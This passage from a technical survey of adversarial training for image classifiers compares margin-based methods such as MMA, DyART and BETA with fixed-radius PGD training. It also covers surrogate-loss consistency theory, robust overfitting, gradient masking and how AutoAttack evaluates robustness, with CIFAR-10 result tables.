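Increasing a point's distance beyond d_max does not change the first sum, and β sets the weight of the second. If every training point is classified correctly and no distance has reached d_max, training maximises the average distance, whereas an SVM maximises the smallest one.

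The algorithm doesn't follow the exact gradient of this objective. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Separate the correctly classified inputs from the misclassified ones.
2. Run PGD on each correctly classified input, using the distance found for that input in the previous epoch as the radius. On CIFAR-10 this takes ten steps.
3. Lengthen the perturbation if it failed, or shorten it if it succeeded. Ten steps of bisection look for the length at which a smooth version of the logit margin is zero.
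4. Store this length for the next epoch, and discard the perturbation if it is longer than d_max.
5. Update θ on the cross-entropy of the misclassified inputs, the correctly classified inputs and the remaining perturbed inputs, with weights 1, 1/3 and 2/3.

Where the smooth margin is zero, the correct class has a probability of exactly one half, so the margin gradient has the same weight for every perturbed input. The true gradient of the distance would give more weight to inputs where the margin changes slowly near the boundary.

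On the small ReLU network, PGD at radius 0.5 found an error with δ = (−0.5, −0.2). Shortening this perturbation until the score is zero gives (−0.435, −0.174), so the estimated distance is 0.435 instead of 0.333. The next epoch would start from radius 0.435. If the network stayed the same and PGD found the worst point in that smaller ball, bisection would reduce the estimate to 0.377. The estimate can therefore improve over several epochs if the network changes slowly.

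The training loss includes a term with weight 1/3 for correctly classified, unperturbed inputs because, without it, the loss became so flat around the inputs that PGD had trouble finding errors. A network trained without this term, with d_max = 32/255, had 53.70% accuracy at ε = 8/255 when Ding and colleagues attacked it directly, but only 46.31% when they added adversarial examples made for other networks. Including the term made the loss surface steeper and reduced this gap from 7.4 points to 3.0. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 86.11% to 84.36%, even though it rewards correct answers on those images. Ding and colleagues explain that PGD finds stronger adversarial examples on the steeper surface, so training puts more emphasis on robustness.

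### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The number after MMA is d_max and the one after PGD is the training radius, both in units of 1/255. "Ramped" means the radius grew gradually during training. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classified it correctly under both direct PGD attacks and attacks transferred from the other networks in the experiment.

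| Training | No perturbation | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| PGD-24, ramped | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 9.66 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
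| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

MMA-32 matches PGD-8 at 8/255 and is clearly better at larger radii, though its ordinary accuracy is less than one point lower. MMA is also much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points, while raising the PGD radius from 8 to 16 lowers it by 16. TRADES is ahead of MMA-32 up to 12/255 and slightly behind from 16/255, but its network is larger.

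Ding and colleagues used the DDN attack to track the ℓ2 distances of 500 training images from the decision boundary. After PGD training at radius 2.5, 37.8% of the images had a distance below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3. By their description, PGD training leaves hard images close to the boundary while pushing easy ones further away. The radius of 2.5 is very demanding, at five times the usual ℓ2 test radius of 0.5. An image is also still easy to attack after its distance rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so fewer tiny distances need not mean higher robust accuracy.

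The advantage at 8/255 disappeared under AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lowers the accuracy of MMA-32 from 47.18% to 41.44%, below the 44.04% it reports for the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of MMA's loss came from attacks that aim at particular wrong classes. One version of APGD left MMA-32 with 50.26% accuracy when the attack sought any misclassification, but 41.74% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn. For the PGD network, the figures were 46.03% and 44.28%, so the attacks that Ding and colleagues used had overestimated the robustness of MMA more than that of PGD training.

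MMA's network was much narrower than that of Mądry and colleagues, which could explain some of the difference. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, used the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, for both methods. Under AutoAttack, MMA had 44.02% accuracy and PGD training had 53.20%. On MNIST, a simpler dataset, MMA had 91.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, compared with 88.50% for the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues.

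### What fixed-radius training does to the distance

Ding and colleagues also proved a theorem about how training at a fixed radius affects d. Let ρ be the largest logit margin that any perturbation within ε can reach before an update, and suppose that the update lowers this largest margin. An attacker then needs a perturbation at least as long as before to reach the level ρ. How this length relates to d depends on ε:

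- If ε is smaller than d, ρ is negative. The attacker reaches ρ before reaching the boundary, so the length is a lower bound on d.
- If ε equals d, ρ is zero and the length is d itself.
- If ε is larger than d, ρ is usually positive. The attacker reaches the boundary first, so the length is only an upper bound on d.

Successful training at a fixed radius ε therefore raises a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary for inputs that are already safe at ε, and an upper bound for other inputs. In either case, the distance itself may not increase. The table shows this for the input (1, 0.5) and three linear classifiers under the ℓ2 norm.

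| Classifier | Score | Distance d | Largest margin within 0.5 | Largest margin within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, 4), b = 0 | 5 | 1 | −2.5 | 5 |
| w = (6, 8), b = −2 | 8 | 0.8 | −3 | 12 |
| w = (1.5, 2), b = −0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.75 | 3 |

For training at ε = 0.5, moving from the first classifier to the second is an improvement because the largest margin falls from −2.5 to −3, but the distance drops from 1 to 0.8. The lower bound, the length needed to reach a margin of −2.5, rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so the distance cannot fall below 0.55. For training at ε = 2, moving from the first classifier to the third is an improvement. The upper bound rises from 2 to 2.8, but the distance again falls to 0.8, and the theorem does not limit how far it can fall in this case.

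The theorem concerns the logit margin, but Ding and colleagues argue that it applies approximately to cross-entropy when ε is small enough, because the gradients of cross-entropy and the smooth margin point in the same direction.

This helps explain why PGD-24 failed. Nearly all distances are close to zero when training begins, so a radius of 24/255 is too large for almost every image. The lower bound then gives no guarantee, and training can reduce the worst margins by making all scores smaller. The third classifier in the table shows some of this shrinking, which in the extreme produces a network that gives every image the same scores. With ten equally common classes, such a network has 10% accuracy, about what PGD-24 achieved. Liu and colleagues proved that for linear models, this constant answer can be optimal at large radii.

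Ding and colleagues avoided the collapse by raising the radius linearly from 0 to 24/255 over 50 epochs. The radius then starts below more images' distances to the decision boundary, so training has time to increase these distances before the radius catches up. The network reached 58.36% ordinary accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. PGD-24 used the same final radius, so its failure was at least partly a problem of optimisation and doesn't prove that no useful solution existed. At a final radius of 8/255, the ramp made almost no difference (46.19% robust accuracy with it and 46.47% without). On MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, the ramp worked so well at large radii that MMA brought no further benefit.

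### Different radii and weights for different images

DDN, the minimum-norm attack that adjusts direction and length separately, is also the basis of a training method. The method trains the network on the perturbations DDN finds, up to a maximum length, and on the unperturbed image when the attack fails. MMA ignores the perturbation of such an image because its distance to the decision boundary seems large enough. On CIFAR-10, with the ℓ2 norm and ε = 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.44% for DDN training and 66.09% for MMA, compared with 67.68% and 69.24% for two PGD-trained networks. The architectures differ, so the small gaps don't establish a ranking, but neither distance-based method had a visible advantage.

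Other methods keep the worst-case loss but treat training images differently. *Customized Adversarial Training* chooses a radius for each image. The usual argument for this, given in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), is that a uniform radius pushes images near the boundary across it, and the network then bends its boundary to fit them and may do worse on other images. GAIRAT and MAIL keep the radius fixed but give more weight to fragile images. GAIRAT measures fragility by the number of PGD steps needed to cause an error, and MAIL by the difference between scores. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, GAIRAT (38.16%) and a version of MAIL combined with TRADES (50.14%) both had lower robust accuracy at 8/255 than plain PGD training.

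Extra training effort on the most fragile images may do little for robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that a perturbation below 0.8/255 could cause it to misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations on these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved its ordinary accuracy. Doing the same to the remaining images badly damaged robustness. A possible explanation is that an image starting below 0.8/255 counts as safe at 8/255 only after its distance to the decision boundary has grown more than tenfold, and training may never get it that far.

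Their method, RAAT, uses smaller perturbations on these images and adds a term that makes the network's outputs vary more smoothly between perturbed images. On a WideResNet-28-10 it reached 87.54% ordinary accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for PGD training. Because the difference is small and RAAT makes two changes at once, the comparison shows little about the value of the smaller radius alone. RAAT also still uses a fixed radius for most images.

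Radii that change during training may introduce another problem. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026), which adapts perturbations for datasets where some classes have few examples, derives a bound on the final robust risk. Part of the bound grows with how much the adversarial examples shift between training steps. A radius that follows the network's current decision boundary could add to this shift, although a larger bound doesn't show that the risk itself increases.

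### DyART

Xu and colleagues tested whether a step of PGD training moves the decision boundary away from the images it trains on. For one batch on each of two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, they used FAB to find the boundary point nearest each image and computed how fast the image's distance to the boundary was changing. The boundary's movement protected some fragile images but made others more fragile. Among correctly classified images with a distance below 8/255, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other.

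Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a penalty on small distances to ordinary cross-entropy. For a correctly classified input with distance d, the penalty is

λ · exp(−αd)/α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

Because exp(−αd) shrinks as d grows, an image close to the boundary has more influence than one further away. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the difference is modest. The weight is 1 at the boundary and 0.83 just below the cutoff. The penalty therefore comes close to raising the average distance of all images within 16/255 of the boundary.

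DyART also follows the gradient of the distance more closely than MMA, because it includes the factor that MMA drops. This factor can be very large, so DyART clips large gradients during training. Xu and colleagues derived the formula for the ℓ∞ norm too, which the proof by Ding and colleagues did not cover.

The remaining difficulty is the search, because ordinary FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step. DyART replaces the highest wrong-class score with a smooth maximum, so one gradient is enough. This creates a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the input than the real one, so pushing it away raises a lower bound on the true distance. With ten classes and the published settings, the right class's score on the soft boundary exceeds the highest wrong-class score by at most log(9)/5, or 0.44. The search takes 20 steps. Training starts with ten epochs without perturbations, because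 a misclassified input has no distance to increase.

In the single-batch test, among images within 4/255 of the boundary on the less robust network, the share whose distance was shrinking fell from 29.2% to 15.3% with DyART. The next table gives the AutoAttack results, in per cent, after full training with the same architecture for every method.

| Training | No perturbation | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
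|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

DyART shows that training on distances can work as well as training at a fixed radius. It has almost the same ordinary accuracy as PGD training and is more robust at every radius, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. TRADES is still more robust than DyART at 12/255 and 16/255, where one might expect a method that increases distances to do best.

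Brooks and colleagues tried to find out which parts of DyART matter by adding them to the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They used only VGG-16 networks, with no weight averaging or generated images. "Burn-in" is the initial period of ordinary training.

| Training | No perturbation | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Linear estimate, burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
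| Linear estimate, burn-in, exponential penalty, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Distance from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Distance from FAB, soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The last column doesn't support Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that burn-in and the exponential penalty improve robustness. The third network looks more robust than DyART under APGD on cross-entropy, but AutoAttack succeeds on almost all images. Training probably made the network's cross-entropy gradient misleading, perhaps by enlarging the scores, as defensive distillation did.

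They also attribute DyART's success to its more accurate gradient of the distance. This is plausible, because better distance estimates alone didn't help. But the table has no network trained with burn-in, the exponential penalty, FAB and the soft boundary but without that gradient, so the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. It also includes no PGD-trained VGG-16 to compare with DyART's 33.24%.

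### Why these methods did not replace fixed-radius training

MMA's results suggest that distance-based methods did not lose only because the main benchmark uses a single radius. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, MMA trails PGD training at all five radii, including those above 8/255. Xu and colleagues developed a competing method and tuned every method for 8/255, so their comparison may understate MMA's robustness at other radii. Still, AutoAttack had already removed MMA's lead on the network that Ding and colleagues trained themselves.

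MMA's search for the nearest error is also a weak point. If the search overestimates a fragile image's distance to the boundary and the estimate exceeds d_max, MMA treats the image as safe and leaves its perturbation out of the update. Liang and colleagues warn that poor solutions to the inner problem can also mislead training at a fixed radius, but there the network still trains on the perturbation that PGD found.

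DyART largely overcame these problems, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 1.5 points higher than that of PGD training and 0.4 higher than that of TRADES. It also needs a longer search than the usual seven or ten PGD steps, a burn-in period, and suitable values for λ, α, r₀ and the soft boundary. Adding generated images helped far more than changing the objective, raising DyART's robust accuracy from 54.69% to 63.89%. In the same year, fixed-radius training with generated images reached 70.69% on a larger network.

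Fixed-radius training could also adopt the most useful findings without estimating distances. Raising ε gradually adds one line to a training schedule and prevents the collapse at large radii. RAAT reduces the perturbation on the most fragile images, which it can identify by testing whether a weak attack succeeds.

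## Where the worst-case loss departs from robust error

Training at a fixed radius usually minimises cross-entropy, while benchmarks count errors. The two measures can rank perturbations differently because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, whereas an error depends on whether some wrong class has a higher probability. Adversarial training uses cross-entropy first to find a perturbation and then to update the parameters.

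In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game*, Robey, Cevher and colleagues (2023) argue that an upper bound on the error is a sound objective for the defender but not for the attacker. Minimising the bound limits the error, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause any error.

### An exact attack that misses an error

Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and that an attacker can reach two points, A and B, within the radius.

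| Point | Probability of the right class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | right | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.71 |

The attacker chooses A, where the classifier is still right, because the loss is three times as high there. The correct class has a low probability at A, but it is still the most probable class because the nine wrong classes split the remaining probability almost equally.

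Robey and colleagues also give a linear example with three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. Within ℓ2 radius 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at δ = (0, 0.8), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The prediction there is still right, and the loss is 0.970. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is 0.920. Although the nearest error is at distance 0.707, a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy finds no error at any radius below 1.

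Such misses can happen only near the decision boundary. Cross-entropy rises with the smooth logit margin that MMA training uses, and with K classes this smooth margin exceeds the ordinary one by at most log(K − 1). An exact cross-entropy attack therefore always finds an error when the largest logit margin within the radius exceeds log(K − 1). This threshold is 0.69 for three classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000. In the linear example, the largest margin is only 0.13. Doubling all the scores would let the attack succeed at radius 0.8 without changing any of the classifier's answers. With two classes the threshold is zero, and both attacks find the same perturbation.

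### What the exact worst-case loss guarantees

If any perturbation within the radius causes an error, the worst-case loss is at least log 2, or 0.693, even if the maximum loss occurs at a perturbation that the model classifies correctly. Robust error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693. Because of this bound, Robey and colleagues' statement that using a surrogate loss in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong.

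The inequality that Robey and colleagues use concerns only the perturbation that the attack returns, which may be harmless, whereas the log 2 bound covers the whole ball. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) proves the two-class version for a general loss, with the loss at a score of zero in place of log 2.

For ten classes, a worst-case loss above log 10, or 2.30, guarantees an error, because the right class then has a probability below one tenth at the worst point and some other class must have a higher one. Between 0.693 and 2.30, the loss alone doesn't determine whether an error exists, and both A and B fall in this range. With 1,000 classes, the range extends to 6.91.

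The guarantee can fail to help in two ways. The first is that the loss stays high. An average worst-case loss of 0.35 allows a robust error of up to 50%, and an average above 0.693 allows any robust error. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust error of about 26%, so its average worst-case loss must be at least 0.18.

The other is that the attack only approximates the maximum. The loss it finds is then a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so dividing it by 0.693 doesn't give an upper bound on the robust error. In an extreme case, known as catastrophic overfitting, a network that Robey and colleagues trained on FGSM examples ended with 94% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under APGD.

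### Which losses also minimise robust error

The log 2 bound is most useful when the worst-case loss can approach zero. If the classes overlap, or an attacker can move inputs of one class onto those of another, even the best classifier has a positive loss. A loss function is *adversarially consistent* if, for every data distribution, classifiers whose worst-case loss approaches its minimum also approach the lowest possible robust error. Calibration is a related condition that applies to one input at a time. In ordinary training with two classes, a convex loss is consistent if its slope at a score of zero is negative. The logistic loss meets this condition.

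Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that convex losses are not calibrated for robust error with linear models. Where both classes are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, and a small perturbation can change the sign of such a score. In 2022, Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent.

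Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. Let φ(α) be the loss when the score in favour of the right class is α. The loss is adversarially consistent if and only if some α satisfies

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

The left side is the average loss of a score α on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. The condition requires a nonzero score, of either sign, to have a lower average loss than a score of zero. The condition fails for a convex loss, because the average of the losses at α and −α is never below the loss at their midpoint, zero.

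| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average loss | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693, at α = 0 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(α − 1)) | 0.731 | approaches 0.5 as α grows | yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)) | 1 | 0.5, from α = ρ | yes |

In a counterexample adapted from Meunier and colleagues, the worst-case logistic loss approaches its minimum while robust error stays at 100%. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker can move any point in it to any other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. A classifier that gives the centre a score of 1/n and every other point −1/n has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always move an input to a point where the answer is wrong. Yet its worst-case loss is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698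 for n = 100, and it falls towards the minimum of 0.693 as n grows. The log 2 bound still holds, but at a loss of 0.693 it allows a robust error of 100%.

Adversarially consistent losses have a practical drawback. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative score, so misclassified inputs provide no gradient for training, as with the error count.

The counterexample is also unusual. An earlier paper by Frank, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), shows that convex losses remain consistent on continuous data if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. For two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions of equal variance, it is essentially unique when ε is less than half the distance between their means. At half the distance, the attacker can shift the two distributions onto each other, which makes the classes indistinguishable.

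Frank then bounded how far robust error can be from its minimum when the loss is close to its own. If the minimum robust error is zero, as it is when the classes are more than 2ε apart, an excess logistic loss of 0.01 means an excess robust error of at most 1.4 percentage points. If one class remains three times as likely as the other everywhere after the best attack, the bound for the same excess loss is 20 points. The constant in the second bound may not be the smallest possible.

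Other work considers only classifiers that a given model can represent. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), Awasthi, Frank and colleagues concluded that many commonly used losses have no guarantee, but proved positive results under assumptions about how well the model can fit the data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends such guarantees to classification with more than two classes, using a family of smooth adversarial losses related to cross-entropy.

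The true classes are plausibly well separated for photographs and imperceptible perturbations. If so, the convexity of cross-entropy matters less than how much loss remains after training. These theorems also assume the exact worst-case loss, which PGD doesn't provide.

### Attacking the logit margin instead

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the defender different objectives. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works in three steps:

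1. For each wrong class, use gradient steps to maximise that class's score minus the right class's score within the ball.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest difference.
3. In training, update the parameters to lower the cross-entropy at this perturbation.

A positive difference means an error, so exact searches would find an error whenever one exists. In the three-class example, BETA finds (0.57, 0.57) or its mirror image. For a neural network, each search can still stop at a local maximum. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the parameter update, because the perturbation maximises the margin instead of the loss that the defender differentiates.

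If an error exists, exact BETA would find a perturbation that causes one, and the cross-entropy there is at least log 2 (about 0.693). The average loss at BETA's perturbations, divided by log 2, is therefore an upper bound on robust error. This bound is at least as tight as the one from the worst-case loss, because the loss at BETA's perturbations can't exceed the worst-case loss.

The method needs one search for every wrong class. At ten steps per search, it computes 90 gradients per image on CIFAR-10, 990 on CIFAR-100 and 9,990 on ImageNet, compared with ten for PGD. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks (FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and APGD). "Best" refers to the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

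| Training | Gradients per attack | Accuracy without perturbation, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

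With ten steps, BETA's best checkpoint is only 0.7 points more robust than PGD's, although BETA uses nine times as many attack gradients. With five steps, BETA is less robust than PGD but more accurate on unperturbed images. BETA's clearest advantage is that its robust accuracy hardly falls by the end of training.

BETA is more competitive as a test of finished networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA from one start gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time, but the version of APGD that targets each wrong class did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* had also attacked each wrong class in turn, but did not use the results for training.

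For two classes, Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* has the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error. The bound is the logistic loss reflected about the origin, −log(1 + exp(α)), where α is the score. Both losses rise as α falls, so the same perturbation maximises both, but their gradients differ. At α = 5, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.007 and that of the reflected loss 0.993, so an attack using the reflected loss doesn't stall on confident answers.

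This change let Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack on certain two-layer networks if an attack with a sufficient margin exists. They also proved that adversarial training converges on linearly separable data when the perturbations are smaller than the margin between the classes. In their experiments, the reflected loss had no significant effect on test performance.

### Robust overfitting

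The fall in robust accuracy late in PGD training is known as *robust overfitting*. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest shortly after the first learning rate cut and then rose, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
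|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline also happens with multi-step attacks, and the network usually keeps much of its robustness. Stopping training early avoids most of the decline. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a small CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of its best checkpoint.

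Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress after the first PGD-trained networks. TRADES reported a robust error of 43.4%, but when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same type of attack.

Other standard remedies helped less. Penalties on the weights left final robust errors of 53.0% and 55.2%, and two forms of data augmentation left 48.8% and 49.1%. Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the decline and made the best checkpoint worse. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted. Only adding images with automatically assigned labels clearly improved on early stopping, reaching 40.2% robust error at the best checkpoint.

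Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate loss for overfitting, since BETA training shows almost no decline. But Rice and colleagues found that the loss rises on perturbed test images while it falls on training images. If the main problem were that cross-entropy misrepresents errors, we would expect the test loss to keep falling while the error rate rose. Because the loss itself diverges between training and test data, the surrogate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BETA may reduce overfitting for another reason, and the experiment covers only one architecture on one dataset.

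Memorisation is a better-supported explanation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. After the learning rate fell, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images while robust test accuracy dropped. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. The effect grew with ε, and removing hard images from the later part of training improved robustness.

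Their theory uses a linear classifier, where hard inputs are those close to the boundary. For the classifier with w = (3, 4), going from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5 raises the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score from 0.27 to 0.82 at the input (0.2, 0.1), but only from 0.00005 to 0.0006 at (2, 1), which is much farther from the boundary. Perturbations therefore make training focus even more on inputs that were already hard.

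Since the best cutoff for removing images is hard to find, Lee and colleagues soften the labels instead. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the given class somewhat below 1, and their method lowers this target further for harder images. The network can then learn from these images without having to assign their given classes a probability near 1.

A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes the related finding that memorising unusual but harmless images improves ordinary accuracy but barely helps robustness. Alongside memorisation, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists another suspected cause, sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes in the parameters raise the loss steeply. Averaging the weights over training reduces the problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust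 learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, which is consistent with the benefit of additional images.

In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that some large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still do well on perturbed test data. The proof requires well-separated classes, good data and a suitable perturbation size. It constructs the networks directly, so it does not show whether PGD training would find them.

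## Measuring robustness: one radius or the whole distribution of distances

The comparisons so far rank training methods by robust accuracy, which depends on the attacks used to test the network. The test doesn't have to use the same definition of robustness as the training, and minimal distances were still used in evaluation after fixed-radius objectives had become standard for training. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test, searches for the smallest perturbation. Some researchers also report distances directly. For example, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, reports accuracies for ℓ∞ attacks and median distances for the other norms.

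### Gradient masking

Attacks can only overestimate robustness, and many of the worst overestimates have come from *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Defensive distillation did this by enlarging the logits. Rounding the input is an even simpler way to do it. Suppose the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change in the input then usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD started at (1, 0.5) never moves, and the input seems safe even at ℓ2 radius 1.5. DeepFool also fails, because it needs a gradient to estimate where the boundary is. The nearest error is actually about 0.93 away, slightly closer than it would be without rounding, when the distance is 1.

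An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. A step of length 1 in the direction opposite to (3, 4) then leads to (0.4, −0.3), which the model misclassifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore demand adaptive attacks, designed for the specific defence, and consider tests with unadapted attacks of very limited use.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the mechanisms. Some defences shatter the gradient with operations such as rounding. Others randomise the network or its input, so the gradient changes at every evaluation and the attacker has to average over many draws. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence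 evaluates a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next evaluation.

Masking often leaves signs, such as black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones. Researchers began to use five such signs as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the checklist doesn't cover every case, so passing it proves little. Even a network without obvious masking can have an inflated score. When Ding and colleagues tested their MMA networks with a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images, it never succeeded where PGD had failed, but AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of MMA-32 by 5.7 points.

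### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, and each attack runs only on the images for which the previous ones failed.

The first two attacks are versions of APGD, which adjusts PGD's step size automatically. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. Each update adds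 momentum by combining three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one.

The small ReLU network used earlier shows why halving helps. With steps of 0.2, PGD alternated between (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1) and never reached the maximum at (0.5, 0.25). Only half of those steps raised the loss, so APGD's rule would halve the step size. Without momentum, a step of 0.1 from (0.5, 0.3) would still jump over the maximum, but a step of 0.05 would land on it. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using the same number of steps. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

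The two versions of APGD differ in their loss. The first maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = (highest wrong logit − right logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator is the logit margin, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. If the right class has logit 5 and the wrong classes have 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5 but makes the probabilities of the wrong classes too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

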